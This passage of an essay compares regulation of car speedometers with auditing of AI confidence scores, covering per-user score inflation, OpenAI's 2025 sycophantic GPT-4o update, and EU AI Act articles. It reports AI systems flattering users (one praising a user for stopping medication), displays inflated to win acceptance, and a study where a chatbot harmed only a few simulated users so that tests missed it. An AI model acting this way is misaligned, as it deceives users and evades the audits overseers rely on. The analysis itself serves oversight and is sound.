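One test car can represent thousands because the regulation defines a vehicle type by features that affect the reading, including tyre size, transmission and the speedometer's constant. An auditor can likewise test a fixed confidence rule from one account.

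When a system adjusts confidence scores separately for each user, checking a few accounts can miss inflated scores in others. If the system inflates scores for 2% of users, an auditor who examines 20 accounts chosen at random has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of finding no affected accounts. She would need to examine 149 accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one.

Accounts the auditor creates may be worse than accounts chosen at random. A new account has no history of following or ignoring advice, so the software would probably treat its owner as an average user. If inflation starts only after someone has accepted 50 answers in a row, a thousand new accounts won't show it. Similarly, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that gave harmful advice mainly to a few simulated users, and standard tests did not detect this pattern.

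A large sample of real users' screens doesn't solve the problem either. If the offsets cancel out, as in the earlier comparison of detection methods, an auditor who sees only screens and outcomes could check them for every user and still approve the display.

### The effects of central control

An adaptive system's scale makes its mistakes more serious. If a score influences a million decisions a day and a faulty re-tuning changes 2% of them, 20,000 decisions a day shift in the direction of the fault. If many banks used the same system to assess loans, their staff could all start trusting the same kind of doubtful application too much in the same week. Speedometer errors vary more from car to car, because tyres wear at different rates and makers choose different margins.

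But an operator that can change every AI confidence display at once can also correct them all together. An authority that finds a bad speedometer design can stop new cars from leaving the factory, but mechanical gauges already on the road stay wrong until someone repairs them. A central log can also cover every confidence score, whereas nobody records what drivers see on their dashboards.

This advantage comes from central software rather than from AI. Apple corrected the signal bars on existing iPhones with an update, and a carmaker that can update its cars remotely could correct a digital speedometer the same way. A correction also can't reverse decisions people made while the display was wrong.

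### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows how quickly one central operator noticed and withdrew a bad change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT, made it flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

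The episode lasted about five days from first release to full withdrawal, much less than the usual two years between inspections of a speedometer factory. But it affected many people. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, though users' approval is a poor test for flattery. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update anyway.

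Users then supplied the evidence that the tests had not, flooding social media with examples before OpenAI withdrew the update (Fortune, 2025). In *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken described a Reddit user's claim that the chatbot had praised their decision to stop taking their medication.

Users could notice the change even though OpenAI had not announced it in advance. The flattery was in the words of the reply, so a reader could recognise it without waiting for an outcome, and a single screenshot of absurd praise was persuasive by itself. Regular users also remembered how ChatGPT had sounded the week before. The update reached everyone at about the same time, so strangers could compare examples and see that they were not alone.

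A screenshot of "76% confident" would not persuade anyone that the score had been altered, because the reader would also need to know that the model's confidence was 70%. If another user saw 64%, the two would first have to discover that they had asked about the same case. The ChatGPT episode is good evidence that a central operator can reverse a change quickly once it knows about a problem, but it gives little reason to expect users to find an altered score.

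No outside body ordered the correction either. OpenAI chose to make it, and the public embarrassment was a strong incentive. An operator whose users had noticed nothing would have lacked that incentive and might have seen higher acceptance of its answers as a success.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act gives outside authorities some power over such an operator. None of the provisions discussed here mentions confidence scores, so how far they cover an altered score is a matter of interpretation.

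Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain kinds of manipulation by any AI system. On the wording in the consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), a breach requires all of the following:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
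- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

Showing Carla 76% instead of 70% so that she accepts a better answer could satisfy the third condition and perhaps the first. It would be unlikely to satisfy the last, because she is better off on average. If software tuned for acceptance instead showed a doctor 76% when the model confidence was 60%, and the doctor gave up a correct diagnosis, the harm could be significant. The operator could not escape the article just by denying that it meant to distort anyone's judgement, because the article covers effects as well as objectives.

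The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on prohibited practices, from February 2025, treat presenting false or misleading information as a possible deceptive technique. They exclude lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. A critic would call an unexplained 76% confidence figure misleading. A defender could answer that a published adjustment is closer to persuasion, although publication is less help to a user who still can't tell how the number she sees was adjusted.

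Unlike the speedometer rule, Article 5 requires significant harm. An authority can reject a speedometer for reading 1 km/h low without showing that any driver was fined. A confidence score that makes a million decisions slightly worse may cause a large total loss without any single harm that clearly meets the Article 5 test.

Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act come closer to ordinary rules for instruments, but they apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's accuracy and limitations, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow them. This could force a provider to tell a hospital about an adjustment, but the explanation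 might not appear on the doctor's screen.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A hidden offset makes correct interpretation harder. But the article mentions over-reliance and not under-reliance, so an operator could find more support in it for lowering Emil's score than for raising Carla's.

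Article 15 requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. This requirement mainly concerns how often the AI is right. A system that is right 80% of the time could truthfully report that figure while displaying 76% confidence in an answer for which the model's confidence was 60%. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it does not specifically require them to record both model confidence and displayed confidence.

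The amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026 left the wording of Articles 12 to 15 alone but changed when they apply.

| Provision | Applies from |
|--|--|
| Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 12 to 15, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 12 to 15, for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

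For AI in products, the Commission may also limit some of these duties where other EU law already gives equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify which ones.

The amendments give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, powers similar to those of a vehicle authority. It can demand information from the operators it supervises, inspect them, and impose periodic payments on those that refuse. It must publish its decisions on breaches, with the operator's name and any penalty. An inspector with these powers could ask for the model confidence that users never see, if the operator had kept it.

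A system already in use when the high-risk duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Whether re-tuning a display counts as a significant change is debatable. A small monthly revision of the offsets might not, but changing the objective from accuracy to acceptance more plausibly would. For a speedometer, the authority, not the carmaker, makes that judgement, because the carmaker must report every modification of the vehicle type.
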